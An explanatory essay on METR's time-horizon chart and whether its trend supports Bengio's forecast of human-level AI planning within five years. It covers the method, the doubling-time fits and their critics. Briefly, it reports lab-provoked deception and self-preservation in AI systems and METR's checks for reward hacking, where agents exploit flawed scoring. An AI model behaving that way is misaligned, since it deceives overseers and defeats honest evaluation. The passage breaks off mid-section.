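# Growth trends in AI planning ability, and whether they point to human-level planning within a few years

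## The claim and the steps it depends on

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and chairs the International AI Safety Report, has argued in public talks since 2025 that AI systems could reach human level at planning within about five years. His evidence is a chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. The chart shows the length of the tasks that the best systems could complete at each date since 2019, measured by the time a skilled person would need, and the line through the points climbs steeply.

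In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, a 2025 talk, Bengio called these tasks "planning tasks" and said the duration of tasks the best systems can manage doubles every seven months. He described the curve as "incredibly straight" and said extending it "means human level in five years". He cautioned that nobody has a crystal ball and that METR had tested only "a particular family of tasks", but said he knew of few other studies that put numbers on progress toward human level so compellingly.

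Bengio also cares about planning more than other abilities because he sees it, especially over long periods, as the biggest gap between the best models and people. In *The future of AI* (2025), his slides for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system, he lists what still separates present systems from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as at least human level on all cognitive tasks. He considers reasoning nearly there and thinks a dangerous system could do without bodily control. The remaining entry is "planning / autonomy / agency". If he is right about the gap, a chart of planning ability is close to a chart of the distance to AGI. Planning also matters for safety, because Bengio thinks the deceptive and self-preserving behaviour that researchers have already provoked in laboratory tests would become far more dangerous in a system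 that could plan over long periods.

The claim's scope and timing vary from one occasion to the next. At a conference in Montréal, Bengio predicted human level in five years "for programming tasks", according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI*. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, wrote only of "software engineering and related research tasks" and gave no date for human level. By January 2026 Bengio was offering a range, which Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026) summarised as running from AI doing most human tasks within five years to slower progress if the technology meets unseen limits.

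The METR study is narrower still. The peer-reviewed version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, forecasts that within five years AI systems will be able to automate many software tasks that now take people a month, if its results generalise to real-world software work. The forecast doesn't mention planning or human-level ability. Many readers besides Bengio have gone further than METR. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR's chart as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complains that people took the chart as confirmation of AGI within five years, when the study provides little evidence about AGI beyond some against the most aggressive forecasts.

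### Planning, execution and agents

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions in advance to reach a goal, and revising the sequence when results differ from what was expected. AI researchers usually break the problem into a starting situation, a goal, a set of possible actions and what each action changes. Planning requires look-ahead, which means working out where a sequence of actions would lead before taking the first one, and rejecting sequences that wouldn't reach the goal.

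Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of getting a shelf installed. Somebody has to decide where it goes, choose a design that fits the room, hire a contractor, agree on a price and check the work. The order matters, because a person who buys the shelf before measuring the alcove may have to start again. Look-ahead prevents this. If the wall turns out to be too weak for the brackets, the goal stays the same but the plan has to change.

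Execution is carrying out the steps of a plan correctly, whoever made the plan. A contractor who drills clean holes exactly where the customer marked the wall executes well but has planned almost nothing, so good execution doesn't show good planning. A bad result doesn't show bad planning either, because one crooked hole can ruin an excellent plan. Sloppy planning can also succeed if mistakes are easy to fix, as when someone can fill and redrill the holes until the shelf is up.

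A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. The surrounding software, which METR calls a scaffold, passes the model's output to a tool such as a command line, feeds the result back to the model and repeats this until the task is finished or the budget runs out. Without the loop, the model couldn't revise its plan, because it would never receive the results of its actions. Bengio and his co-authors use "agentic capabilities" to mean the ability to plan, use tools and work autonomously toward goals over extended periods. Planning is only one of these abilities, so a test of all of them together doesn't measure how well a model plans.

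### Time horizons and the straight line

METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it, or the time experts estimate that person would take. METR expects a system with a 50% time horizon of two hours to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR calculates the time horizon by timing people on a set of tasks and fitting a curve to the system's successes and failures on the same tasks.

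The hours in a two-hour horizon measure how difficult the tasks are, not how long the system runs. METR notes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its page of current measurements and explanations, that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The doubling time is the period in which the time horizon of the best models grows twofold. If the horizon starts at H₀ and the doubling time is d months, then after t months it is

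H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

With a doubling time of seven months, a horizon of one hour becomes two hours after seven months, four after fourteen and eight after twenty-one. The gains are one hour, then two, then four, so on ordinary graph paper the curve bends upward ever more sharply. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives

log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/d,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/d. A logarithmic axis performs this step by its spacing: equal distances along it stand for equal ratios, so the distance from one hour to two is the same as the distance from four to eight. Exponential growth, which multiplies by the same factor in every period, therefore climbs by the same height in every period.

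The time horizons that Lee (2026) lists for successive models in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* show why METR uses a logarithmic axis. GPT-3.5 could handle tasks of about 30 seconds, GPT-4 four minutes, o1 forty minutes, GPT-5 three hours and Claude Opus 4.6 twelve hours. On an ordinary axis twelve centimetres tall, with Opus 4.6 at the top, GPT-4 would sit less than a millimetre above the bottom. On a logarithmic axis, the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 takes up more room than the step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, because the first is three doublings and the second is two, even though the first added three and a half minutes and the second added nine hours. The straight line that impressed Bengio gives real information about the ratios between horizons, but a point that looks slightly off the line can be off by many hours.

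### The argument in six premises

A straight line on this chart supports a prediction of human-level planning in 2030 only if six premises hold, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

1. *Human time measures difficulty.* Tasks that take people longer have to be harder for AI systems too, at least on average. The evidence is records of people and systems attempting the same tasks. The relation can fail: one of the study's main authors, writing for METR (2026), points out that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid software jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, even though price ought to be a decent stand-in for engineers' hours. The author doesn't know why. Nor can just any pile of work count as long. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out.

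2. *Horizons grow at a steady rate.* Here the evidence is the scores of successive models, and how well an exponential curve fits them compared with other curves. Seven months is METR's figure for the whole period since 2019. Recent growth looks faster, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. That is awkward for the argument as well as helpful to it: a shorter doubling time brings the date forward, but a rate that has changed once may change again.

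3. *The growth will continue.* No point already on the chart can establish this. What helps is knowing the causes of past growth, such as computing power, training data and new training methods, and how long companies can go on increasing them.

4. *What grows is planning.* Testing this takes experiments that pull planning and execution apart, for instance by giving a model a correct plan and seeing whether it can carry it out, or by asking for the plan alone. A single pass or fail at the end of a long task can't do it.

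5. *The ability carries over to real work.* Measurements in other fields, company records and field experiments all bear on this. The METR author reports that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a screen, are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that at 80% success the AI systems there manage real tasks of only about 16 and 9 minutes, the OpenAI figure after his own adjustment. Estimates derived from benchmarks run more than thirty times longer.

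6. *Some horizon counts as human level.* This one calls for a definition, and experiments can only help once somebody has supplied it.

METR's own forecast depends on the human-time scale, the steady growth rate and that rate continuing, and it is explicitly conditional on the results applying to real software work. Bengio's conclusion also requires that the tests measure planning, that the result extend beyond software, and that some point on the scale represent human-level planning. Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, objects in particular to extending the result beyond software. He suspects that companies have been generating a lot of training data aimed at software benchmarks, which is harder to do where nobody can check answers directly, so progress in other areas might look quite different.

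The premises also differ in how their failure would affect the forecast. A change in the growth rate would move the predicted date. A fixed gap between benchmarks and real work would delay it, but exponential growth closes even a thirtyfold gap in about five doublings. A widening gap is much worse for the argument, and Naam contends that this one is widening. If the tests mostly measure reliable execution, the trend could continue exactly as predicted while planning ability lags far behind.

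Bengio's reading has some support. METR's typical multi-hour task is a stretch of debugging in which each fix exposes new problems, which make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. An agent that completes such a task must be revising its approach, and revision is part of planning. The study attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with improved logical reasoning and tool use. The ability to adapt to mistakes supports Bengio's reading, but reliability and tool use look more like execution.

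One objection to his view is that the tasks put agents that don't look ahead at little disadvantage. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, cites METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work: none involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. Rivals, scarce resources and serious consequences for mistakes are what make it worth thinking before acting, so without them an agent can get far by trial and error.

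Two results from late 2026 also suggest that the length of task an agent can finish and the quality of its decisions about what to do can grow at different speeds. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of such tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, but still struggle with research judgment and with planning experiments. METR's latest results, published in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include some open-ended work. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed ones useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Neither result isolates planning from knowledge or taste.

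### What "human-level planning" could mean

The phrase has at least three readings, and the five-year claim fares differently under each.

Human-level planning could mean matching a planner on formal problems. A planner is a program that takes a complete description of a situation, a list of permitted actions with their effects, and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. This is the cleanest test of planning because another program can check the answer without anyone carrying out the plan. But it is an odd standard for *human* level, because people are bad at long puzzles of this kind and planners can be very good at them. METR's chart provides little evidence about this ability because its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

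Completing a month-long project is closer to what the chart measures. METR counts a month as 167 working hours, and METR's author estimates that the long-run trend will reach that length in 2030. An AI with a 50% horizon of a month would still fail half of the month-long projects, and the author notes that some work is worth automating only at success rates above 98%. METR's human times fit a new hire or an outside contractor, and someone who already knew the project could finish sooner. Most projects of that length also involve working with other people, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained.

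Running an organisation for years is the most demanding reading of "human-level planning", and probably the nearest to what people fear or hope for. The planner has to choose the goals and deal with other people who have their own plans, and the consequences of a choice may take years to appear. The time-horizon scale starts to lose its meaning at this length, because it measures the serial labour of one person, while many people work in parallel during an organisation's three years. The METR author asks whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or do that person's job with no supervision. The author concludes that there is no right answer, because none of METR's tasks involves going back and forth with a human.

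The same author sees a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, because if a system can do whatever people can do, there is no task length at which people still succeed and the system fails. An exponential trend, which is a straight line on METR's chart, has a finite value at every date, so it would never reach human level in this sense unless each doubling came sooner than the one before.

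## How a time horizon is measured

METR has changed its tasks since March 2025, but it still calculates time horizons in essentially the way described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

### The tasks

METR's first task suite, TH1, had 170 tasks from three sources. The shortest are 66 Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), single steps in a programmer's work that take between one and thirty seconds. In one of them, the person or model picks the file most likely to contain a password from credentials.txt, installation_notes.txt, main.py and launcher_win.exe. METR needed tasks this small because GPT-3 failed everything longer and GPT-2 couldn't run as an agent. METR wrote the SWAA tasks before seeing how any model did on them, to avoid accidentally favouring or handicapping the models.

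Another 97 tasks, which take between one minute and thirty hours, come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a collection covering software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. In one 56-minute task, the solver gets example files in two data formats, and has to work out the rules for converting one format into the other and write a Python script that applies them.

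The last seven are research-engineering problems from RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours. In one, the solver gets a language model with scrambled embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for words) and has to recover as much of the model's original performance as possible.

The kind of task changes with its length. Tasks under a minute are multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions, while longer ones require an agent to use tools. In several of the eight-hour tasks, the agent tries to get the highest score it can. METR found a jump in success rates at the boundary between the shorter SWAA tasks and the longer HCAST tasks.

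### Timing the people

For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience, most of them from leading universities. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a custom web app, because the usual set-up adds several seconds, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds.

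In RE-Bench, people instead had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could. The average score of those who spent seven to nine hours became the pass mark for the AI systems. These people could use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark.

An HCAST task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed it, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR prefers the geometric mean because people's times differ by ratios more than by fixed amounts, and because it predicts the models' success better. Using ordinary averages would increase the task lengths by about 25%, according to METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026).

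Only successful attempts count towards a task's length, which on HCAST and RE-Bench means 286 of the 558 attempts. Using the failures properly would require estimating how the chance of success on each task rises with the time spent, and that would take far more attempts than METR could collect. METR also thought many of the failures were poor evidence of how hard a task would be for a model. Some people lacked the expertise, some seemed to get bored, and the pay scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up and move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

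The drawback is that the slowest people drop out of the record. Suppose three people would need two, four and twelve hours, and the third gives up after eight. The recorded length is 2.8 hours, the geometric mean of the two finished attempts. With all three, it would have been 4.6 hours. METR accepts that this makes task lengths too short, especially for long tasks, where often fewer than half the people finished. On its own, this bias would make the models look less capable than they are.

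METR also applied the method to the people whose times set the scale. Their 50% horizon was about an hour and a half, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. METR considers this figure artificially low, for the same reasons it ignores failed attempts. But it is a good reason not to read "human level" off the chart, because OpenAI's o3 has a longer horizon of 110 minutes.

### Running and scoring the agents

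For most models, METR used a simple scaffold that ran whatever command the model issued. OpenAI's o1 struggled with it, so METR gave o1 a more elaborate scaffold called Triframe. In Triframe, the model writes a plan, proposes three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, and scores all six. The software then runs the one with the highest score. METR's software therefore supplied some of the planning routine behind o1's result.

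Each agent attempted each task about eight times in the original study, and six times under the procedure METR now describes. A program scores every attempt. If the score is continuous, METR sets a pass mark, which for HCAST is the target that the timed people were aiming for. METR also looks for reward hacking, where an agent earns a passing score without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Automated searches and people flag suspicious attempts, and several human reviewers decide which to rescore.

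Many tasks in the suite also belong to families of similar tasks. One family consists of making crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that can make one can probably make the others. To stop large families from dominating the results, METR gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. A family of sixteen then counts as much as four unrelated tasks, a compromise between counting it as sixteen tasks and counting it as one.

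### From passes and failures to a horizon

METR then fits a logistic curve for each AI system, which gives the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − β·log₂ t))).

The curve is easier to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Rearranging gives

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α − β·log₂ t.

Here α is the logarithm of the odds of success on a one-minute task, because log₂ 1 is zero, and β is how much that logarithm falls each time the task length doubles. The fitting procedure finds the α and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, after applying the family weights. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses this form of the curve. METR puts the horizon directly into the formula and uses natural logarithms, which rescales β but describes the same curve.

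At a 50% chance of success the odds are even, so their logarithm is zero and α = β·log₂ t. The 50% horizon is therefore

t₅₀ = 2^(α/β).

At 80% the odds are four to one, so α − β·log₂ t has to equal ln 4, and

t₈₀ = 2^((α − ln 4)/β).

A hypothetical system with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and β = 0.6 has an α of about 3.54, since log₂ 60 is about 5.91. The exponent for its 80% horizon is (3.54 − 1.39)/0.6, or about 3.6. The 80% horizon is therefore 2^3.6, or about 12 minutes, which means the system fails a fifth of tasks of that length. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than a one-hour task, so the logarithm of the odds of success is −1.2 and the chance of success is about 23%. This slope is realistic, because it makes the 80% horizon about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, and METR found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter.

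The 80% horizon comes from the same curve as the 50% horizon, and two numbers fix that whole curve. If a model gets better at very hard tasks, the curve can flatten, and its 80% horizon can then fall. A few failures on very easy tasks also flatten the curve a good deal, because it otherwise puts success on those tasks near certainty. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every task under fifteen minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, dropped from twelve hours to nine even though the altered record was strictly better.

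A 50% success rate mostly reflects a mix of tasks the system can do and tasks it can't, and the time a task takes people isn't enough to tell which it can do. GPT-5 had a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes on TH1. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, the system passed every time or failed every time, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts had been independent draws from the fitted curve.

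### The larger suite of January 2026

In January 2026 METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1. It added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and revised 53, usually because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or the task was too easy to reward-hack. METR also moved its runs to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, which made relatively little difference to the results.

| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
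|---|---|---|
| SWAA tasks | 66 | 66 |
| HCAST tasks | 97 | 157 |
| RE-Bench tasks | 7 | 5 |
| All tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, with measured human times | 6 | 5 |

Adding more long tasks narrowed the error bars. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the range fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But METR points out that the human times for 26 of the 31 longest tasks are estimates. Nobody has successfully completed most of the long tasks while being timed, and these tasks now determine the measured time horizons of the best models.

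The estimates of task length are rough. METR thinks 80% of single timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. It checked the estimates only against tasks that people later completed while being timed, so we don't know whether they are as accurate for tasks that no one finished.

One person who wrote an HCAST task has little faith in METR's time estimates. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* explains that METR's estimate for the task relied mainly on the hours reported by a playtester. The author had to recruit the playtester, and both of them earned more if the number was higher. The author says they were honest, but the incentive was terrible.

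Changing the tasks also changed the measured horizons of models that had stayed the same. GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, while those of two GPT-4 versions fell 35% and 57%. Because the newer models' horizons rose and the older ones' fell, estimated growth since 2023 was about a fifth faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it attributes to adding tasks without a rigid selection rule.

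### Does human time measure difficulty?

In METR's original data, the logarithm of the time a task takes humans accounts for about four fifths of the variation in the models' average success rate. This is a strong relationship, but one is easier to find when task lengths range from one second to thirty hours.

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 and 26 AI systems, estimating each task's difficulty largely from which systems had solved it. Difficulty rose almost steadily with each doubling of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely rose. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on METR's chart. Some of the models released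 around 2023 and 2024 crossed this range, so their gains in minutes exaggerate how much they improved.

When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each system's ability score without converting it into human time, the result, after rescaling, looked almost identical to METR's chart. This is good evidence that the models improved on these tasks at about the pace shown. The claim that this improvement has a natural unit, hours of human work, is weaker.

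In May 2025, Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, had admired the tasks, including one on matching payments across time zones and currencies that takes an expert nearly 24 hours, and thought the technical paper was mostly responsibly written. But they objected to using time as the measure. The time it takes to count the words in a passage depends almost entirely on its length, and Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" for five years while Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon. They argued that one reasonable set of counting and question-answering tasks might take an average of 30 seconds and another 20 minutes, and GPT-4 could score 50% on both, in which case its four-minute horizon would be an accident of which tasks were collected.

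Anyone can get a long time horizon out of a machine by choosing tasks that are slow for people and trivial for the machine. *METR Time Horizon 2.0*, a satire that METR had no part in, applies METR's method to Microsoft Excel with 23 tasks and finds an 80% horizon of 6.5 hours, more than double that of the best AI model on METR's chart.

METR's rules deal with the crudest versions of this. The people it times have the same computers and tools as the agents, whereas Excel's rivals had to work unaided. Counting the words in a very long passage isn't a long task by METR's definition, because many people could split the work. But METR doesn't have, or claim to have, a general answer to the objection that another sensible set of tasks would give a different time horizon. The original paper states that a horizon is always relative to a field, a set of tasks and the skill of the people timed. METR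 also names the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction, and that figure only covers different selections from the tasks it already has. *How to game the METR plot* points out that TH1 had just 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were competing.

### Level and growth

Errors in the growth rate of time horizons can shift a forecast much more than errors in their level. In an example from METR, o1 has a horizon of 39 minutes and horizons double every 218 days, so they reach one month 4.8 years after o1's release. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be 0.6 years later, but if the true doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later.

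Most of what Marcus and Davis say about time concerns how long the time horizons are, rather than how fast they grow. If every task's true length were half its stated length, every horizon would halve and the growth rate would stay the same. Their objection applies to growth only if the mix of tasks changes with length, so that an hour means something different among the longest tasks. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, and the faster growth under TH1.1, suggest that this happens to some extent.

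The critics also object to the 50% success threshold. The chart doesn't show which questions a model will answer reliably or when it will solve a particular problem, and they call it absurd to conclude that o3 can do everything a person can do in 1.7 hours. METR also rejects that conclusion. Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% cuts the horizons by a factor of four to six but leaves the growth rate almost unchanged. This is a weaker reply than it seems, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve.

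Nobody has measured time horizons at the success rates of 98% or more that some jobs need. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. METR expects growth at that level to follow a similar trend, but it has no data to show this.

### Witkin's case against the human times

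Witkin criticises the sample of people whose times set the scale. The HCAST team recruited 140 people, mainly through the professional networks of METR's employees, and they made 563 attempts. This gave about three successful timings per task in TH1. He thinks it ridiculous to generalise from so few people from the same circles to how long a task takes "humans". He dislikes METR's publicity for the same reason. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that introduced the chart, describes the measure as "the length of tasks AI agents can complete", which Witkin says is not what METR measures.

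Witkin criticizes the pay just as harshly. People earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses. Anyone who succeeded got half the hourly rate for the average time spent on the task, and the fastest person got the full rate for that time. Witkin argues that because only one person could win the speed bonus, everyone else had a financial incentive to work slowly.

METR thinks the pay encouraged people to guess or give up early. Hourly pay may also have made successful attempts slower, which would raise the recorded length. Early quitting would lower it by removing people who would have succeeded slowly. Nobody has tested these effects by paying a second group differently.

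Witkin's best evidence comes from METR, which gave contractors several real issues from one of its code repositories and compared their times with those of the staff who maintained it. The maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Witkin concludes that METR's task lengths are inflated, so a "five-hour" task might take someone with the right expertise only an hour.

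METR interprets the same results as showing what its scale means. The AI systems' success rates fitted the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. For example, adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer under five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half, and the models failed all of their roughly 30 attempts. The contractors' times were therefore the better guide to how hard a task is for an AI, at least in this test of a handful of issues and three models. METR accepts that its hours reflect how long a newcomer would take, so Witkin is right about the level if the question is whether an AI system could replace an experienced employee.

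His argument about growth is more worrying for the forecast. He expects specialists to save little time on short tasks and a lot on long ones, so time horizons would grow more slowly if they were based on specialists' times. Suppose specialists were no faster than contractors on ten-minute tasks but six times faster on ten-hour tasks. Time horizons that rose from ten minutes to ten hours by contractors' times would have risen from ten minutes to only 100 minutes by specialists' times. That is a tenfold increase instead of sixtyfold, or 3.3 doublings instead of 5.9, so a doubling time of seven months would become more than twelve.

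METR replies that its longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as its shortest, so even errors that grow with task length wouldn't change the doubling time much. The same sixfold error would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to a little under nine months. The trend since 2019 is therefore fairly robust to such errors. Recent growth is less so, because it took place among hours-long tasks, whose times are mostly estimates. METR reports that its own Tom Cunningham has said that if the estimates for long tasks are systematically off, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

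The error could also make growth look too slow. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, METR found that people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead lengthens short tasks proportionally more than long ones, so removing it would lower the horizons of older models and make growth steeper. Witkin has shown that the growth rate is less certain than it looks on the chart, but not that it is too high.

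He is also right that METR's error bars leave out the uncertainty in human times. METR has since acknowledged this and tried to estimate the effect. Correcting for the noise might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The cut is largest for the strongest models, so the correction would also slightly lower estimates of recent growth.

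### Public solutions and tidy tasks

A model may also have seen the answers in training. Witkin matched 35 of TH1's 46 HCAST families to the HCAST team's ratings of this risk. Eleven of those families consisted of tasks with public solutions, and another ten consisted of tasks that were public without solutions. He concludes that the leak inflates scores unevenly. If newer models have absorbed more of this material, the leak would also inflate measured growth.

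METR estimates that about 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 are public, and has recalculated the horizons without them. Most 50% horizons rose or fell by no more than 5 to 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its horizon fell by 40%, from almost twelve hours to just over seven, and the five RE-Bench problems accounted for nearly all of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at this sort of optimisation problem.

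Witkin's remaining objection is that the tasks are artificial, which he supports mostly with limitations METR itself acknowledges. The tasks lack rivals, scarce resources and mistakes with serious consequences. They must also be scorable by a program, which rules out most questions of judgment, and their environments change only when the agent changes them. METR rated its HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 such kinds of "messiness". For each extra point, the success rate was about 8 percentage points lower than the task's length predicted.

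Witkin thinks METR's headline should have been the result for the messier half of the tasks, where no model had a success rate above 30%. That limit can't apply to the shorter tasks in the peer-reviewed version, because success on tasks of under an hour rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and tidier halves. Messiness clearly lowers success rates, and METR found no sign that it slows their growth. But the tasks averaged only 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, while METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

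## How a doubling time is fitted

The logistic curve gives one time horizon per AI system. To get a growth rate, METR fits a second line, this time through the horizons of many systems. It takes the logarithm of each horizon, plots it against the day on which the company announced the model, and finds the straight line

log₂ H = a + b·d

that runs closest to the points, where d is the date in days. "Closest" means that the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line add up to as little as possible, a method known as least squares. The slope b is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/b. A slope of 0.005 means a doubling every 200 days.

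METR leaves out models that were already behind the best model when they were released, because it wants to know how fast the best systems improve. Of the 33 models with a horizon on TH1, METR counts 17 as state of the art.

### From two points to many

On TH1.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) has a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) has a horizon of 320 minutes. The second horizon is 5.33 times the first, which is about 2.4 doublings (log₂ 5.33 ≈ 2.4). The models were announced 273 days apart, so the horizon doubled about every 113 days.

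This ignores every model in between. OpenAI's o3 reached 121 minutes in April 2025, and GPT-5 reached 214 minutes in August. A least-squares line through all four points gives a doubling time of 120 days instead of 113. Both extra points lie above the straight line between the first and last points, but o3 is earlier and further above it, so it raises the left end of the fitted line and makes the slope gentler.

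Two-point estimates also vary widely depending on which two models are compared. On TH1.1, horizons double every 89 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 and every 188 days from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5, so the growth rate seems to have halved in the autumn of 2025. On TH1, the same three models have horizons of 56, 138 and 289 minutes, which give doubling times of 126 days and then 102, so growth seems to have sped up instead.

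A regression over many models dampens these swings, but it doesn't treat all models alike. The least-squares slope is

b = Σ(dᵢ − d̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²,

where yᵢ is the logarithm of a model's horizon, and d̄ and ȳ are the averages over all models. A model's pull on the slope is proportional to its distance from the average date, so the oldest and newest models matter most. In the full series the oldest is GPT-2, from February 2019, whose two-second horizon comes entirely from the short SWAA questions. The points for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are stand-ins. OpenAI no longer offered the originals, so METR tested the closest models it could get and plotted them at the originals' dates.

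### METR's estimates up to January 2026

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes exploratory work that METR did before it arrived at a seven-month doubling time. This work covered nine models from 2023 and 2024 and used no tasks shorter than a minute. The horizons doubled about every six months, with very wide error bars, and about every three months when METR kept only the 2024 models. METR judged that no extrapolation from this data would be robust, and wrote the SWAA tasks to extend the trend line back to 2019.

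METR uses a bootstrap to put an interval around the doubling time. In each of 10,000 rounds, it draws task families at random, then tasks within those families, then individual runs, allowing repeats at each step. It then recalculates every horizon and refits the line. The middle 95% of the resulting doubling times runs from 166 to 240 days.

That range is surprisingly narrow, given how uncertain each horizon is. The interval on TH1.1 is 32 to 106 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 170 to 729 minutes for Opus 4.5. Taking opposite ends of these intervals would give a doubling time between the two models of anywhere from 61 to 400 days. But the errors are closely related. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and a suite that happens to contain easy ones raises every model's horizon, which moves the whole trend line up without changing its slope much. METR is therefore more confident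 in the slope than in any single horizon.

The table gives METR's figures from the paper and the January 2026 update. The last column converts each doubling time into growth over a year.

| Suite | Models from | Doubling time (days) | Interval (days) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1, in the paper | 2019–2025 | 207 | 166–240 | 3.4× |
| TH1, January 2026 | 2019 onward | 196 | 162–223 | 3.6× |
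| TH1, January 2026 | 2023 onward | 165 | 129–211 | 4.6× |
| TH1, January 2026 | 2024 onward | 109 | none given | 10× |
| TH1.1 | 2019 onward | 196 | none given | 3.6× |
| TH1.1 | 2023 onward | 131 | 107–161 | 6.9× |
| TH1.1 | 2024 onward | 89 | none given | 17× |

METR never ran the models from before 2023 on TH1.1, so the 196-day doubling time in the fifth row comes from a line fitted to both their old TH1 horizons and newer models' TH1.1 horizons. Each shorter window drops the oldest models and keeps the rest, so 196, 131 and 89 days are not independent measurements of an ever-faster trend.

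A one-year forecast is almost five times higher with a doubling time of 89 days than with one of 196 days, and the 89-day figure has no published uncertainty interval. In its paper, METR expressed little confidence in its 2024–2025 trend because it had only seven leading models from that period.

### The correction of March 2026

All of these figures predate a correction to METR's software. Until 3 March 2026, the software that fits each logistic curve subtracted a penalty proportional to β² from the measure of fit it was maximising (METR, 2026). Statisticians use such penalties, known as regularization, to keep a curve from fitting noise in the data, but this one made every curve slightly too shallow.

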